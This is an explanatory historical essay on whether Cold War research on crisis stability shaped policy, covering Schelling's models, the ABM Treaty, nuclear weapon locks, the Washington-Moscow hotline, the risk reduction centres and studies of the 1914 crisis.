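When forces are secure, a first strike barely reduces the retaliation, so a government should wait unless it is almost certain of an attack, but when forces are vulnerable, a one in five chance of attack is enough to justify striking first. If a crisis then leads one government to put the chance at one in four, it should strike. A rival that knows this should expect an attack and strike as well, even though both governments would have preferred peace.

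Schelling began with a game of this kind. He gave each side a known probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake. If both probabilities were below a threshold, neither side attacked on purpose, and thinking about the other's fears changed nothing, but if either probability was even slightly above it, both sides attacked at once. Schelling had expected fear to build up gradually, as each side worried about the other's worries.

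One unexpected lesson from the game was that a country can gain by making itself less able to launch a surprise attack, because an enemy that feels safe has less reason to strike. Schelling argued that in some cases a country should improve its enemy's warning system at its own expense.

Schelling then used a second model, about warning systems, to get the gradual build-up he had first imagined. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but produces more false alarms, which raises the chance of attacking by mistake. Each side keeps adjusting its system to the danger it sees from the other. Suppose, for illustration, that each side raises its own chance of a mistaken attack by half of any rise in the other's. If a fault adds 4 percentage points to the first side's chance, the second adds 2, the first adds another 1, and so on. The process settles with the first side's chance up by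 4/(1 − ¼), or about 5.3 points. But if each side answered every point with 1.2 points, the increases would keep growing. The balance is stable when the product of the two response rates is less than one.

### What counts as a stabilising weapon

Schelling arrived at RAND in late summer 1958 and soon combined his idea with Wohlstetter's work on protecting bombers. He argued that the balance was stable only when neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. This led to conclusions that were strange by ordinary military standards. A weapon that could kill only civilians was defensive, because its owner gained nothing by using it first, while an accurate weapon aimed at enemy missiles was dangerous, because it was most useful in a first strike. The Navy was already developing missile submarines, and Schelling thought Americans should want both countries to have them. He wrote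 that the United States had to search for methods of detecting submarines while hoping that no such methods existed.

Schelling also showed that having fewer weapons could make a country less safe. Suppose a country wants 100 missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs about 200 to reduce them to 100. If it has 400, the attacker must aim two at each, or 800. If it has 800, the attacker must aim three at each, or 2,400. Cheating on an agreement is therefore harder when both sides are allowed many missiles. Schelling said this calculation was too simple to justify an arms race, but it did show that disarmament would not always make the balance more stable.

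### Where the idea came from

Wilson, a historian who interviewed and corresponded with Schelling before Schelling died in 2016, traces his idea of stability to his training as a Keynesian economist in the 1940s. Many other scholars have treated stability as a product of game theory, or as something any rational strategist would have discovered. As a Keynesian, Schelling built models in which national income and total demand keep adjusting to each other. To test whether an economy would settle, he drew two curves and checked whether one crossed the other from below. The same test appears in almost the same words in his 1958 model of surprise attack, after he had set the game aside.

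Schelling never saw the connection, but the mathematical resemblance is close and Wilson's evidence is persuasive. This means we can't accept the idea of crisis stability on the authority of game theory. The idea could still be right, since a borrowed model can fit its new subject.

Wilson also concludes that strategists were "stapling the idea" of stability "onto policies already decided". Wohlstetter's group had spent years recommending that the bombers be protected before Schelling wrote his paper. After the paper circulated at RAND in spring 1958, Wohlstetter began to use its language. In a draft that September he wrote "The balance is unstable", crossed out "unstable", and then wrote that it took ingenuity to devise a stable equilibrium.

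This account has the order of events right but overstates the break. RAND had argued in 1956 that an unprotected bomber force would invite attack, because the enemy could win only by striking first. It also said that both sides could protect their forces, and called the possibility of protecting America's own "the most important element of stability in the military situation." Wohlstetter's team at RAND had therefore used the word "stability" and made part of the argument two years before Schelling's paper. Schelling added the idea that fear could drive both sides into a war neither wanted. His idea came too late to explain the first changes to bomber bases, but early enough to affect arms control.

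### From Geneva to the Kennedy administration

The first diplomatic opportunity came in autumn 1958, when American, British, French and Soviet experts met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attack. RAND supplied background papers and some members of the American delegation, and Wohlstetter wrote "The Delicate Balance of Terror" while helping to direct this work. The conference ended without an agreement, and its main effect was on the strategists, who spent months working out which weapons and inspections would make a surprise attack less attractive.

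Schelling and Halperin used this thinking to argue for arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which described both countries as partly "trapped by our military technology". *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin 2026) recounts that the book reached members of the new Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration. Many of these officials had come from RAND or from universities in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Schelling taught. In May 1961 a panel named after Schelling reported to the government on war by accident, miscalculation and surprise attack.

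Few ideas in social science have reached people in power as easily as crisis stability did, but that doesn't show it influenced their decisions. The best-documented case of Kennedy reading Schelling's work is a July 1961 paper on using nuclear weapons to pressure the Soviets over Berlin, which had little to do with making the nuclear balance stable. The administration also had aims other than stability, including defending Western Europe against larger Soviet armies. Its promise to do so was more believable if the United States might use nuclear weapons first. As Gavin argues, American leaders never fully accepted a world in which both sides were equally vulnerable.

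### The treaties of 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive weapons, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The ABM Treaty allowed each country only two small missile defence sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. The interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

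The ABM Treaty is the best evidence that the theory of stability influenced diplomacy. Governments don't normally promise to leave most of their own cities undefended, and the theory gives a reason to do so. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, which would make striking first more attractive. If both countries in the earlier illustration had such defences, *a* might fall from 80 to 30 and *c* from 95 to 70, while *b* stayed at 100. The threshold would then fall from 0.94 to 0.5. The treaty's exception for missile silos also fits the theory, because defences there protect the ability to retaliate.

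The theory preceded the treaty by more than a decade, and American negotiators used its language. They proposed criteria for stability such as mobility and reduced vulnerability, according to the historian Susan Colbourn, whom Gavin quotes. But Richard Nixon, who signed the treaty, did not believe in the theory. Declassified records show that he wanted nuclear superiority and thought the United States could gain from seeming reckless in a crisis. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, said in a meeting that crises had always come from political causes and not from "the arms race as such."

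Other people's ideas could still have shaped the terms of the treaty the two men signed. The theory may have influenced the officials who drafted the treaty and made it easier to defend in public. Without the theory, cost and doubts about the technology might have led to some limit on missile defences, but probably not to a treaty that presented vulnerability as a benefit. The theory is not needed to explain the freeze on launchers, since governments had agreed to limit numbers of weapons long before anyone wrote about crisis stability.

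The treaty's effect on the risk of war is disputed. It prevented a large competition in missile defences, and many people think it made both sides safer. But few American experts had expected the existing Soviet system, Galosh, to work. If the doubters were right, Galosh posed little threat to stability, and the United States had cheaper ways to overcome it.

The limits on offensive weapons were weaker still by Schelling's standard. They did not restrict how many warheads a missile could carry, and his arithmetic had assumed one each. If every missile carries three, a country with 800 missiles has 2,400 warheads, which by his figures is enough to reduce an opponent's 800 missiles to about 100. After 1972 the United States also spent heavily on the MX and Trident D-5 missiles, whose accuracy made them better at destroying Soviet forces. A government committed to the theory would have been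 more reluctant to build them.

### What Soviet leaders made of it

Soviet leaders understood the danger of accidental war at least as early as Schelling did. Wilson quotes a November 1957 interview in which Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, warned that a bomber pilot might misread a signal and start a war by chance. In April 1958 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how American bombers could take off because of a false radar signal and meet Soviet bombers over the Arctic, with each fleet mistaking the other for an attack. He was objecting to the American alert, which Soviet leaders saw as a cause of the danger rather than a protection against it.

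The argument against missile defence was less welcome. According to Gavin, the Soviets thought it bizarre to call defensive weapons destabilising. They still signed the ABM Treaty, but this doesn't prove that they had come to accept the argument. They may have wanted to save money or to stop the United States from building a better system.

Soviet behaviour after the treaty doesn't settle the matter either. Under pressure from military chiefs who disliked the agreements, Leonid Brezhnev deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe. NATO governments saw it as a threat. But it was hard to destroy because it was mobile, so Soviet officials could easily defend it by the standards American negotiators had proposed.

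### Was the theory sound?

The dispute over the SS-20 supports Gavin's complaint that nobody defined stability clearly. Some strategists used the word for forces that could survive an attack, and others for a relationship with few crises. The two goals can conflict. If each side is sure the other won't risk nuclear war, it may feel freer to start smaller fights, an argument known as the stability-instability paradox. Strategists also disagreed about how easily a balance could become unstable. Elaborate treaties were hardly necessary if a few surviving weapons were enough to deter, but small changes in weapons mattered a great deal if the balance was as delicate as Wohlstetter claimed.

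Gavin's larger objection is to the history that Schelling and his colleagues relied on. They feared surprise attacks like Pearl Harbor and accidental wars like the one they believed had begun in 1914. But in 1941 the United States had made demands of Japan that both governments knew were likely to lead to war, so only the place and timing of the attack were a surprise. Most historians now think that governments chose war in 1914 and were not forced into it by railway timetables and mobilisation plans. Gavin concludes that wars come from political disputes, and that strategists paid too much attention to weapons. He points out that the Americans and Soviets reached a basic settlement over Germany and Berlin in 1963, when the United States still had a large nuclear advantage. Their relations worsened in the years after the 1972 treaties.

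This is a strong argument against treating unstable weapons as a sufficient cause of war, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that vulnerable weapons make a political crisis more dangerous. In the worked example, politics largely determines *q*, the chance that the other side will strike, while the weapons determine how high *q* can rise before striking looks sensible. A settlement that keeps *q* near zero may do more good than any change in forces, but governments can't always get one. Earlier wars are also an imperfect guide to missiles that arrive in half an hour.

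RAND's use of Pearl Harbor was also better than Gavin's criticism implies. The 1956 report said that American staff officers had discussed whether Japan might soon attack, so it did not describe the attack as a bolt from the blue. The officers thought an attack improbable because the risks to Japan were too great. Japanese planners put their chances of success at between 40 and 60 per cent and decided to go ahead. The lesson was that an enemy may accept a gamble that its victim considers foolish, which is still a good reason to protect the forces that deter it.

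The best defence of the theory is that it was useful to arms control. Schelling recalled in 2013 that its lessons had taken more than a decade to become obvious, but called them "sensible, simple, and effective." Wilson observes that much of the debate after 1960 was about which weapons were stabilising. In its 2010 review of nuclear policy, the US Defense Department still judged a treaty by whether it supported stability through an assured ability to retaliate. This is conceptual use on an unusual scale, because officials who disagreed about particular weapons were asking the same question about them. The theory was clearest when applied to vulnerable bombers and hidden submarines, and much less help with a weapon like the Trident D-5, which was hard to destroy at sea and accurate enough to threaten the other side's missiles.

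## Did research produce the weapon locks, the hotline and the risk reduction centres?

Between 1962 and 1988 governments adopted three measures against accidental war: coded locks on American nuclear weapons, a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and two risk reduction centres that exchange military notices. Researchers had proposed a version of each beforehand, but so had engineers, senators or journalists, which makes it hard to say how much the research contributed. Research probably contributed least to the locks and most to the centres.

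### A sociologist's memorandum and an engineer's switch

In the late 1950s the United States was introducing "sealed-pit" weapons, which had their nuclear material built in. In earlier bombs, crews had inserted it separately. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group examined a warhead for the first long-range missiles and warned that anyone who understood the circuits could set the warhead off with "a handful of equipment, a little time and the intent", and that guards were the main protection. This account comes from *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) by Stevens, a former safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the electrical parts of nuclear weapons.

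Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, studied the same danger with a statistician, Albert Madansky, and a psychiatrist, Gerald Aronson. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé (1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of sensors that keep a warhead inert until they detect the conditions of a real launch. The danger included deliberate acts by disturbed or disloyal people as well as mistakes, so the study was also relevant to deciding who should be allowed near a weapon.

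A good safety record was weak evidence that detonations would remain unlikely, because the military was about to handle many more weapons and keep more of them ready for use. Suppose, for illustration, that each operation carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a detonation. Crews would have about a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 operations without one, but the chance of at least one detonation in the next 50,000 would be above 99 per cent.

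Engineers were already working on the problem. In July 1957, fifteen months before Iklé's memorandum, the deputy secretary of defense had asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built the weapons, how to make them safer. Carl Carlson of Sandia wrote the reply. He was in contact with Iklé, who visited the laboratory and looked at its hardware. Carlson suggested a locked cap over the connector through which a warhead receives its signals. Stevens thinks Iklé's idea of a lock inside the warhead was perhaps the first conception of what became the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without authorisation.

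The lock that the laboratories built had a different origin. Sandia had developed switches that closed only when a missile accelerated, but these did not work for demolition charges, which are not launched. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that closed when it received a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon, so a code could replace the acceleration. In 1960 two of his colleagues described the switch at a routine briefing for Harold Agnew, a division head at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Stevens traces the PAL to this briefing, and Iklé has no role in that account.

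### Why Kennedy ordered the locks

Late in 1960 Agnew toured NATO bases as an adviser to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress. American law required the United States to keep custody of the weapons it supplied for allied forces, but the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, thought this custody had become nominal. The transcript of a closed session shows the committee discussing the danger of espionage, sabotage or a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable allied country (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). Agnew realised that the coded switch could keep stolen weapons from working. The committee recommended such electronic devices in its report to the president, and the laboratories began developing them.

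In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina, and two four-megaton bombs fell from it. One went through most of its arming sequence but did not explode because a switch was still set to "safe", according to the National Security Archive (2022). The accident showed that the danger in Iklé's title was real, although the locks that Congress wanted were mainly meant to stop people from using weapons without authorization. In October Sandia recommended coded controls and a rule that nobody should be alone with a weapon.

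The military was less worried. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of notes on declassified documents, describes a 1961 paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff found the existing arrangements satisfactory. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, disagreed and proposed mechanical and electronic locks. John Pender, a State Department official, pointed out that a lock couldn't stop anyone from seizing a weapon but would probably remove the main reason to do so. In August, with tension rising over Berlin, President Kennedy asked for urgent measures to strengthen control of the weapons in Europe. The National Security Archive recounts elsewhere that he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons for allied forces until plans for locks were under way.

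On 29 May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a list of options. The memorandum and the president's order appear together in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner distinguished four things a lock might do:

- stop a single psychotic person;
- meet the legal and political requirements for American control;
- stop American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or battle;
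- make weapons useless to a group or government that had captured them.

He thought the available equipment would give "probably decisive" protection against psychotic individuals and would deter unauthorised use by troops. Captors with enough time might still defeat the equipment unless engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tampered with the lock. The cheapest programme cost about $3 million and covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and some allied aircraft on alert. The most complete programme cost about $23 million and covered every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, including those in American hands. Kennedy chose the most complete one on 6 June.

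Iklé's memorandum preceded the order by more than three years, but the records mostly connect the order to other people. Holifield credited Agnew with the proposal, and Wiesner relied on the AEC's recommendations. Stevens does credit Iklé with drawing national attention to the risk and supporting further research on hardware, which is evidence of conceptual use. Still, Kennedy would probably have ordered the locks even if Iklé had found the danger negligible, because the committee would have had the same fears about allied colonels and Sandia would have had the same switch.

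Iklé has a stronger claim to have influenced how people were screened. Stevens writes that Iklé's work helped lead to a formal programme for checking the reliability of people in critical jobs. He shares the credit with John Rawlings, an Air Force officer who had argued that hardware alone could not make weapons safe enough. Iklé later became under secretary of defense for policy.

### How far the services complied

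The armed services worried that a lock might keep a weapon from working when they needed it. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Joint Committee that an attack could destroy a headquarters before it sent out the codes, leaving American troops with useless weapons. The committee did not fully support Kennedy either. Its members had wanted locks on weapons in allied countries but objected to putting them on American ships. The services also had the name changed from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link, which made the device sound less like a restriction.

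The programme moved quickly in Europe. By Stevens's account, Air Force units had their first kits about seven months after the money became available, although the batteries and chargers soon caused trouble. In March 1963 the government gave the work the highest national priority, as recorded in the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). The services and the Pentagon moved more slowly elsewhere. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on the long-range missiles based in the United States until officials had studied whether locks were feasible.

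The locks could protect the weapons only if access to the codes was restricted. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, reported that the Strategic Air Command had set the locks on Minuteman missiles to all zeros. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* recounts his exchange with Robert McNamara, Kennedy's former defense secretary, who thought the locks were essential and said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him. The Air Force has denied using such a code. But Wiesner had told Kennedy in 1962 that commanders could, if necessary, give the combination to the American officer guarding each weapon, which would restore the old state of readiness. The order settled what equipment the weapons would carry but left open how tightly the codes would be controlled.

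The services resisted other safety devices for similar reasons. When Sandia engineers called their acceleration switches "goofproofers", the Air Force replied that it had no "goof off" personnel. Years later, engineers gave a new bomb a safety switch that needed a signal the old F-4 aircraft could not send in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the signal on the ground. The Air Force bypassed the switch instead, so bombs on alert lost one of their two protections against accidental detonation.

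The locks very likely lowered the risk that a thief or a rogue unit could set off a weapon in Europe. They may also have had the unwelcome effect of making Kennedy more willing to send weapons abroad. He had held back weapons meant for allied forces partly because he doubted that the United States controlled them, and plans for locks removed that reason.

### A line between two capitals

Even more people contributed to the hotline than to the lock. Miller (2020) reports in *Nuclear Hotlines* that people had suggested a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders by 1958, without success. Schelling promoted the idea and gave some of the credit to *Red Alert*, a 1958 novel by the British writer Peter George. In the novel, an American general sends bombers against the Soviet Union without authority, and the two governments must communicate to stop them. Jess Gorkin, editor of the American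 newspaper magazine *Parade*, campaigned for a direct line and lobbied both presidential candidates in 1960, as well as Khrushchev.

Schelling's more original contribution was to explain why enemies would need to talk after a war had begun. A war can stay limited only if both sides understand the limits, and they may not be able to agree on them just by watching each other's actions. Ending an unintended nuclear war would be harder still, because each government would have to convince the other that it was really stopping, even though ordinary communications might have been destroyed.

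Both governments had formally proposed better communication before the Cuban missile crisis, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. In September 1961 Kennedy presented the United Nations with a disarmament programme that included a commission to study risks such as "failure of communication". An American draft treaty of April 1962 called for rapid communication between heads of government, and in July the Soviet Union added a similar measure to its own draft. But these were plans for general and complete disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate the communications measure from the rest. Disagreement over disarmament therefore held up the measure, although the two governments nearly agreed on the measure itself.

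In October 1962 some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. Kennedy's advisers once had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what he wanted. On 12 December the United States proposed a new list of measures at the Geneva disarmament talks, this time saying that governments could adopt them one by one. The Soviet Union accepted one of them, a communications link, on 5 April 1963, and the two countries signed the agreement on 20 June. The line opened on 30 August as a teletype circuit with a radio backup, so the leaders exchanged written messages rather than speaking by telephone.

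The research came before the hotline agreement but is only loosely connected to it. The American paper of December 1962 was titled "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation ...", which is close to the subject of Schelling's 1961 panel. The resemblance suggests that officials and strategists described the danger in similar terms, but it is weaker evidence of influence than a memorandum tracing the proposal to the panel would be. After the Cuban missile crisis, both leaders knew from experience that slow messages were dangerous, and they would probably have wanted a direct line even if Schelling had never written about one. The earlier work may have saved time, since the United States had a proposal ready within two months of the crisis.

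### What the leaders sent over it

The hotline's first serious test came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the superpowers supported opposite sides. Neither government had used it in the tense weeks before the war, but they exchanged twenty messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. FAS credits the hotline with preventing the Soviets from misunderstanding the movements of American ships in the Mediterranean.

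Miller's account is less comforting, because in it a threat sent over the hotline made the crisis more dangerous at its worst moment. President Johnson used the line to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States was trying to restrain Israel. Kosygin replied that the fighting in Syria had not stopped, and warned that Soviet military action might lead to a clash and "a grave catastrophe". Johnson then ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria to show determination. The crisis eased partly because Israel had captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

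Later leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he sent a message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Carter said he used the line for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The two governments also used it in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Maranzani writes in *In Case of Emergency the Washington-Moscow Hotline Turns 50* that President Reagan used it twice, over Poland and Lebanon.

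None of this proves the hotline useless. A threat may be safer if it arrives quickly and intact, and Johnson's reassurances might have arrived too late by ordinary channels. But a fast link helps only if leaders want to reassure each other and believe what they read. In *Close Calls*, Taylor and Bean criticise institutions' accounts of the hotline for spreading "instrumental illusions" about communication.

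The hotline was also badly suited to ending a nuclear war, which was Schelling's hardest case and one of his main reasons for recommending it. The governments added satellite circuits under a 1971 agreement, but a Harvard group warned in 1983 that the hotline might survive only the most limited nuclear exchange. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991, after a 1984 agreement had added fax machines.

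### From crisis control to routine notices

By the early 1980s some researchers wanted people at each end of the hotline whose only job was to prevent crises. In 1982 ACDA commissioned a study from William Ury and Richard Smoke of the Nuclear Negotiation Project at Harvard Law School. They examined ten American-Soviet crises since Cuba and questioned officials about past negotiations. They submitted their report, *Beyond the Hotline*, in spring 1984, and The Harvard Crimson covered it in *Study Group At Law School Drafts Plan To Deter War*. They thought the most likely path to nuclear war was a crisis that got out of control through miscalculation, miscommunication or accident, and that arms reductions alone would not prevent this. They proposed a centre where Soviet and American officers would watch together for dangerous incidents. They also wanted the president and his advisers to practise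 with a crisis game.

Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, had already proposed similar "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow in 1982, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). Their working group published an interim report in 1983. The finished Harvard study therefore can't have given them the idea, though its authors may have helped to develop and publicise it.

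The working group contributed more directly to the centres' design. Two of its members, Blechman and Krepon (1986), wrote *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, a report for a Washington research institute. They recommended separate national centres that would begin by exchanging routine information. The staffs could later prepare together for nuclear terrorism and exchange technical facts in an emergency. National leaders would still settle any dispute through diplomats or the hotline. Blechman and Krepon acknowledged that the Soviets might use the centres to spread disinformation or collect intelligence, but thought professional staff could manage these risks.

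Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to study the idea at their first summit, in November 1985. Their governments signed an agreement on 15 September 1987, and the centres began work on 1 April 1988. They were much narrower than the early proposals:

| Function | Who proposed it | In the 1987 agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet and American officers keeping watch together | Ury and Smoke | No |
| Talks on nuclear doctrines and forces | Nunn and Warner's group | No |
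| Joint planning for nuclear terrorism | Blechman and Krepon | No |
| Routine notices of military activity | Blechman and Krepon | Yes, starting with missile launches |

Each government could also send other messages as a gesture of good will. The State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, which prints the text with a short history, states explicitly that the governments did not intend the centres to manage crises. The equipment was modest: fax machines, satellite circuits and encryption keys on floppy disks.

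Some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for shrinking the plan, perhaps to limit the influence of Congress. But Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, cite CIA reports that American negotiators had suggested several roles for the centres, including notices of military exercises, and that the Soviets insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters. Blechman and Krepon had expected most of the work to be technical. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences report also said the centres would be better at avoiding crises than at managing them. So the result disappointed those who wanted a joint crisis centre, but it kept the part that the designers considered most practical.

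The path from proposal to decision is clearer for the centres than for the locks or the hotline. Members of the working group wrote the design, and Nunn and Warner sponsored a Senate resolution in 1984 asking Reagan to negotiate. Both attended the opening of the American centre. But the governments might have set up a similar channel anyway. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which they signed in December 1987, required a great many notices, and without the centres the negotiators would have needed something like them. By the end of 1988 the centres had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages, nearly all of them about the INF Treaty.

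### What the centres have done since

The work grew with each new treaty. The American centre exchanged about 5,000 messages with other governments in 2022, according to figures its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov. Of these, 2,073 concerned New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons. The figures show that the system worked reliably but not that it made war less likely, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede.

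Two incidents give a better idea of the centre's value. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces while a military link in the Pentagon was out of action. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In January 1995, Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the crews who watched for missiles. When the crews detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders briefly considered whether to activate the equipment for ordering a nuclear strike.

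Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice through the Russian centre, which is in the defence ministry, would have prevented the alarm. That is plausible, though someone in the ministry would still have had to pass it on. Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, so she is not impartial about the system the treaty used.

Russia suspended its part in New START in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The United States kept sending notices until June. The link between the two countries' centres was still open in October 2023, and operators tested it every two hours. Both governments had promised to keep announcing ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. New START was due to expire in February 2026, which would end the centres' largest single source of messages. The agreement that created the centres has no expiry date, and a government that wants to leave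 must give a year's notice. The centres can therefore outlast the treaties they mainly served, but they would have much less to do.

### Prepared ideas and political openings

All three ideas were several years old when governments acted on them. The Cuban crisis created the opening for the hotline, but Kennedy had signed the order for the locks four months before it. The locks had their opening because a new president was already worried about Berlin and had a critical report from Congress. In autumn 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, which alarmed both superpowers and helped Nunn and Warner win support for the centres. American officials did not know how frightened Soviet leaders were that autumn, and American intelligence agencies examined the matter thoroughly only in 1990. Serious discussion of the centres had to wait for Gorbachev and the 1985 summit.

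A crisis seems to have favoured proposals that officials could adopt without settling a larger dispute. The clearest evidence is that only the communications link became an agreement in 1963, although the United States had proposed other measures too. Kennedy's programme of 1961 also included observation posts at air bases and transport centres, and advance notice of military movements. The American paper of December 1962 again offered several measures against accidental war, after the same crisis that preceded the link. The link was a telegraph circuit, which did not require either country to admit foreign inspectors or change its forces.

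The measures were cheap and simple, but they also needed support from people in office. Holifield's committee brought the coded switch to the president's attention, and two senators from different parties continued to back the risk reduction centres until the Soviet leadership changed. Gorkin and Schelling advocated the hotline for years, but it made little progress until Kennedy and Khrushchev had their own reasons to want it.

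## What did studies of leaders in crises find, and did governments use them?

The theory of crisis stability assumed that leaders would weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of striking. From the late 1950s, psychologists and political scientists studied how leaders actually reason when frightened and short of time. They coded old diplomatic documents, ran laboratory experiments and put officials into mock crises. They found good evidence that leaders misjudge opponents and overlook their own options, but weaker evidence for the best-known explanations of these errors. Governments paid for some of the work and officials took part in the mock crises, but there is little sign that a finding changed a decision about nuclear weapons.

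### Measuring hostility in July 1914

In the early 1960s, a group at Stanford University that included the political scientists Robert North and Ole Holsti began using records from the weeks before the First World War as data. The governments involved had since published large collections of secret papers, so researchers could compare what leaders wrote with what their armies did. The US Navy's weapons-testing station at China Lake, California, supported some of the research.

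*Violencia y hostilidad*, the Spanish version of a 1964 paper by Holsti, Brody and North, described a crisis as a repeating sequence. One side acts, and the other side's leaders form a view of the act, express an attitude of their own, and act in turn. On 29 July 1914, for example, Russia mobilised part of its army to deter Austria-Hungary. German leaders saw this as a serious threat, threatened within hours to mobilise, and did so three days later.

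The researchers collected documents signed by senior leaders of five great powers between 27 June and 4 August. They extracted more than 5,000 statements of what the leaders perceived or felt, including 986 about hostility between the two coalitions. Coders rated the intensity of each statement from 1 to 9. They also rated the violence of 354 military events taken from histories and newspapers. The researchers then divided the documents into twelve equal batches, so the earlier batches cover up to two weeks and the later ones only a day or two.

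Average hostility in the Dual Alliance of Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from 3.5 at the end of June to 6.9 on 1 and 2 August. Of the five attitudes the team measured, which included friendship and frustration, only hostility predicted military violence after the team allowed for the other four. The team then correlated the violence of each coalition, the Dual Alliance and the Triple Entente of Britain, France and Russia, with three possible causes.

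| Correlation with a coalition's own violence | Dual Alliance | Triple Entente |
|---|---|---|
| The other side's violence in the previous period | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Hostility that leaders perceived towards themselves | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hostility that leaders expressed towards the other side | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The Entente's actions most closely followed what its opponents had just done, while those of the Dual Alliance most closely followed its own leaders' hostility. Holsti and his colleagues thought the two alliances differed because the Dual Alliance had been deeply involved in the crisis from the start. If they were right, governments in a severe crisis would respond less to what their opponents did, so deterrence could fail when it was most needed.

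The figures are too weak to establish this. With only twelve periods, the gap between 0.46 and 0.68 could easily be chance. Hostility and violence both rose as war approached, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The researchers also acknowledged that Austria-Hungary had deliberately planned a local war against Serbia that had little to do with what the other great powers were doing. Such a plan would weaken the link between one side's actions and the other's, even if its leaders were calm.

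The team also concluded that the Dual Alliance exaggerated its opponents' violence while the Entente underestimated it. This depends on comparing scores for hostility with scores for violence, although a 5 on one scale need not equal a 5 on the other. The conclusion about the Entente also depends on five of the twelve periods, in which its leaders' perception of hostility towards themselves has a score of zero. That is below the bottom of the scale and presumably means that the coders found no such statements. In the other seven periods, the hostility they perceived scored slightly higher on average than the violence of their opponents' latest actions.

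### How many choices did the leaders see?

In *The 1914 Case*, Holsti (1965) used the same documents to test how stress affected leaders. He concluded that under stress they became more concerned with time and the immediate future, and saw fewer choices for themselves than for their enemies. Two people coding the documents separately agreed well, with a reliability of 0.87.

Kaiser Wilhelm and the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, each believed that somebody else could stop the war. When Wilhelm learned of the Russian measures, he wrote "Then I must mobilize too!" and told the Tsar that only Russia could still prevent disaster. He also thought that Britain could calm the crisis at once with a serious word to Russia and France. Grey thought that Germany could arrange mediation if it would only "press the button". Leaders may say such things to shift the blame, but Holsti found much the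 same pattern in papers meant only for a government's inner circle.

Peacetime planning had in fact removed some of the options that leaders wanted in the crisis of 1914. Russian generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone, and the German chief of staff told the Kaiser that he could not redirect the army to the east at the last minute.

Holsti concluded from the 1914 crisis that secure nuclear weapons do not make a crisis stable by themselves. No country in 1914 could destroy another's ability to fight back with one sudden blow, yet in the last week before the war leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could and would. For a crisis to be stable, leaders must also believe that waiting is better than acting, and that the enemy believes it too. This is a useful correction to calculations that consider only how many weapons would survive.

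The main objection is that leaders may have taken a calculated gamble. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, quotes the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, as saying in 1918 that circumstances had forced Germany into "a policy of utmost risk". Holsti himself cited a 1941 survey of wars by the sociologist Theodore Abel, who found that governments calculated carefully and decided to fight long before the fighting began. Both accounts can be partly true, since a government can choose a gamble calmly in early July and lose sight of ways to avoid war by the end of the month.

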